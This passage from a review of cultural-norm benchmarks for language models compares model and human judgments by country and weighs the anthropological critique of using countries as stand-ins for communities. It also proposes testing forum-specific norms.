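| Participants from | What they would do | What most people would consider appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
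| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |

In Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, people's willingness to depart from a norm exceeded the approval they expected from others. The opposite was true in South Africa and the United States, where people followed some norms that they regarded as optional. A test that measured only willingness or only expected approval would give a different picture of each country.

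On the same questions, GPT-5.4-mini, Llama and Qwen chose the norm more often than people did, while OLMo chose the preference much more often. Mistral was among the closest to people, although it almost never allowed a preference in the main test, so the format of the question evidently affects its answers a great deal. The survey varied the countries and the other person's age and gender, but apparently not who wanted what, so there is no human figure to compare with the 26.2% for cases where both people would drop the norm.

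People often disagreed, and the models didn't reproduce this well. GPT-5.4-mini matched the majority's choice most often. The researchers also had each model answer as people of different countries, ages and genders, to see whether its answers varied most on the scenarios that divided people. The correlation between the model's variation and human disagreement was only 0.24 for GPT-5.4-mini, the best of the six models.

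Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues link this to research showing that people see more variety within their own group than in others. If so, the greater agreement about distant countries may reflect shared stereotypes more than shared knowledge. This disagreement also suggests that a single correct answer for each country is least realistic for the people who know that country best.

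### A country as a stand-in for a community

Nearly all of these comparisons treat a country as a community, and anthropologists have long objected to this. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) apply the objection to 20 benchmarks. They argue that states are political creations shaped by colonial history and migration, and that their borders don't enclose a single culture. A test that labels a norm "Chinese" leaves out ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within China, as well as people of Chinese descent elsewhere. They list six benchmarks with this problem but omit NormAd, which also assigns every story to a country.

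They also object that NormAd, CASA and Social Chemistry 101 treat the majority's view as the right answer. Anthropologists regard disagreement about norms as part of a culture, not as measurement error. The objection also applies to the distance method. Suppose 90% of a country's people rate shaking hands with a colleague of the opposite sex 8 out of 9, while a religious minority of 10% rates it 1. The national average is 7.3. A model that gives 7.3 has a distance of zero from the country but is 6.3 points away from the minority. Members of that minority may be using the same assistant to prepare for a job interview.

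Testing by country is practical because large surveys, such as the one covering 90 societies, sample people by country, and no comparable survey covers thousands of smaller communities. People in the same country also usually share laws, schools and news media, and users name countries themselves, as in "I'm visiting Japan next week". AlKhamissi and colleagues partly accept the case for using countries. They consider the nation a useful category as long as testers treat it as one layer among several, alongside local and cross-border communities.

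This reply justifies using country averages as a starting point, but not treating them as the norms of everyone who lives there. Testers could use the data they already have to report how much people within a country disagree. If two groups within a country differ more on a norm than two countries do, country is the wrong unit for that norm.

A country's norms also change over time. The 90-society study asked models to estimate how ratings had shifted over two decades and checked their answers against a survey from 2000 to 2003. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction right for 65% of scenarios, and the other three models for 46% to 52%. Always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right for 56%. A model may have trouble telling a country's present norms from those of a generation ago, which also appear in its training text.

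### Smaller communities

There is much less evidence about communities within or across countries. The 90-society study includes one such group, university students. Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate students' ratings as well as those of people in general, and for the average scenario the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.73 across societies. The real ratings of students and of the full samples correlated at 0.98. This gap suggests that the model exaggerated how much students differ from everyone else, although the real ratings overlap heavily because students made up most of the full samples. Comparing students with non-students would be a better test.

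AlKhamissi and colleagues point to FLEAD, a method that models each annotator separately. It showed that religious groups interpret offensive language differently, which a majority vote would hide. They also mention JiraiBench, which examines how meanings change between online platforms and among people living abroad, but they describe it as only a first step.

Online forums are an unusual case because models are trained on a great deal of what people write there. Social Chemistry 101 draws on Reddit posts but doesn't record the norms of any particular forum. The group chats in LoSoNA are invented, but they come closer to representing a forum's customs.

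A tester could apply the distance method to a real forum without any new theory. The tester would ask forum members and a sample of the general public to rate the same replies, such as a one-word answer, a joke about the question, or a correction of somebody's grammar. The replies on which the two groups disagree would form the test. The model would then write its own replies in the forum, with no description of the forum's customs, and members would rate them without knowing which replies came from the model.
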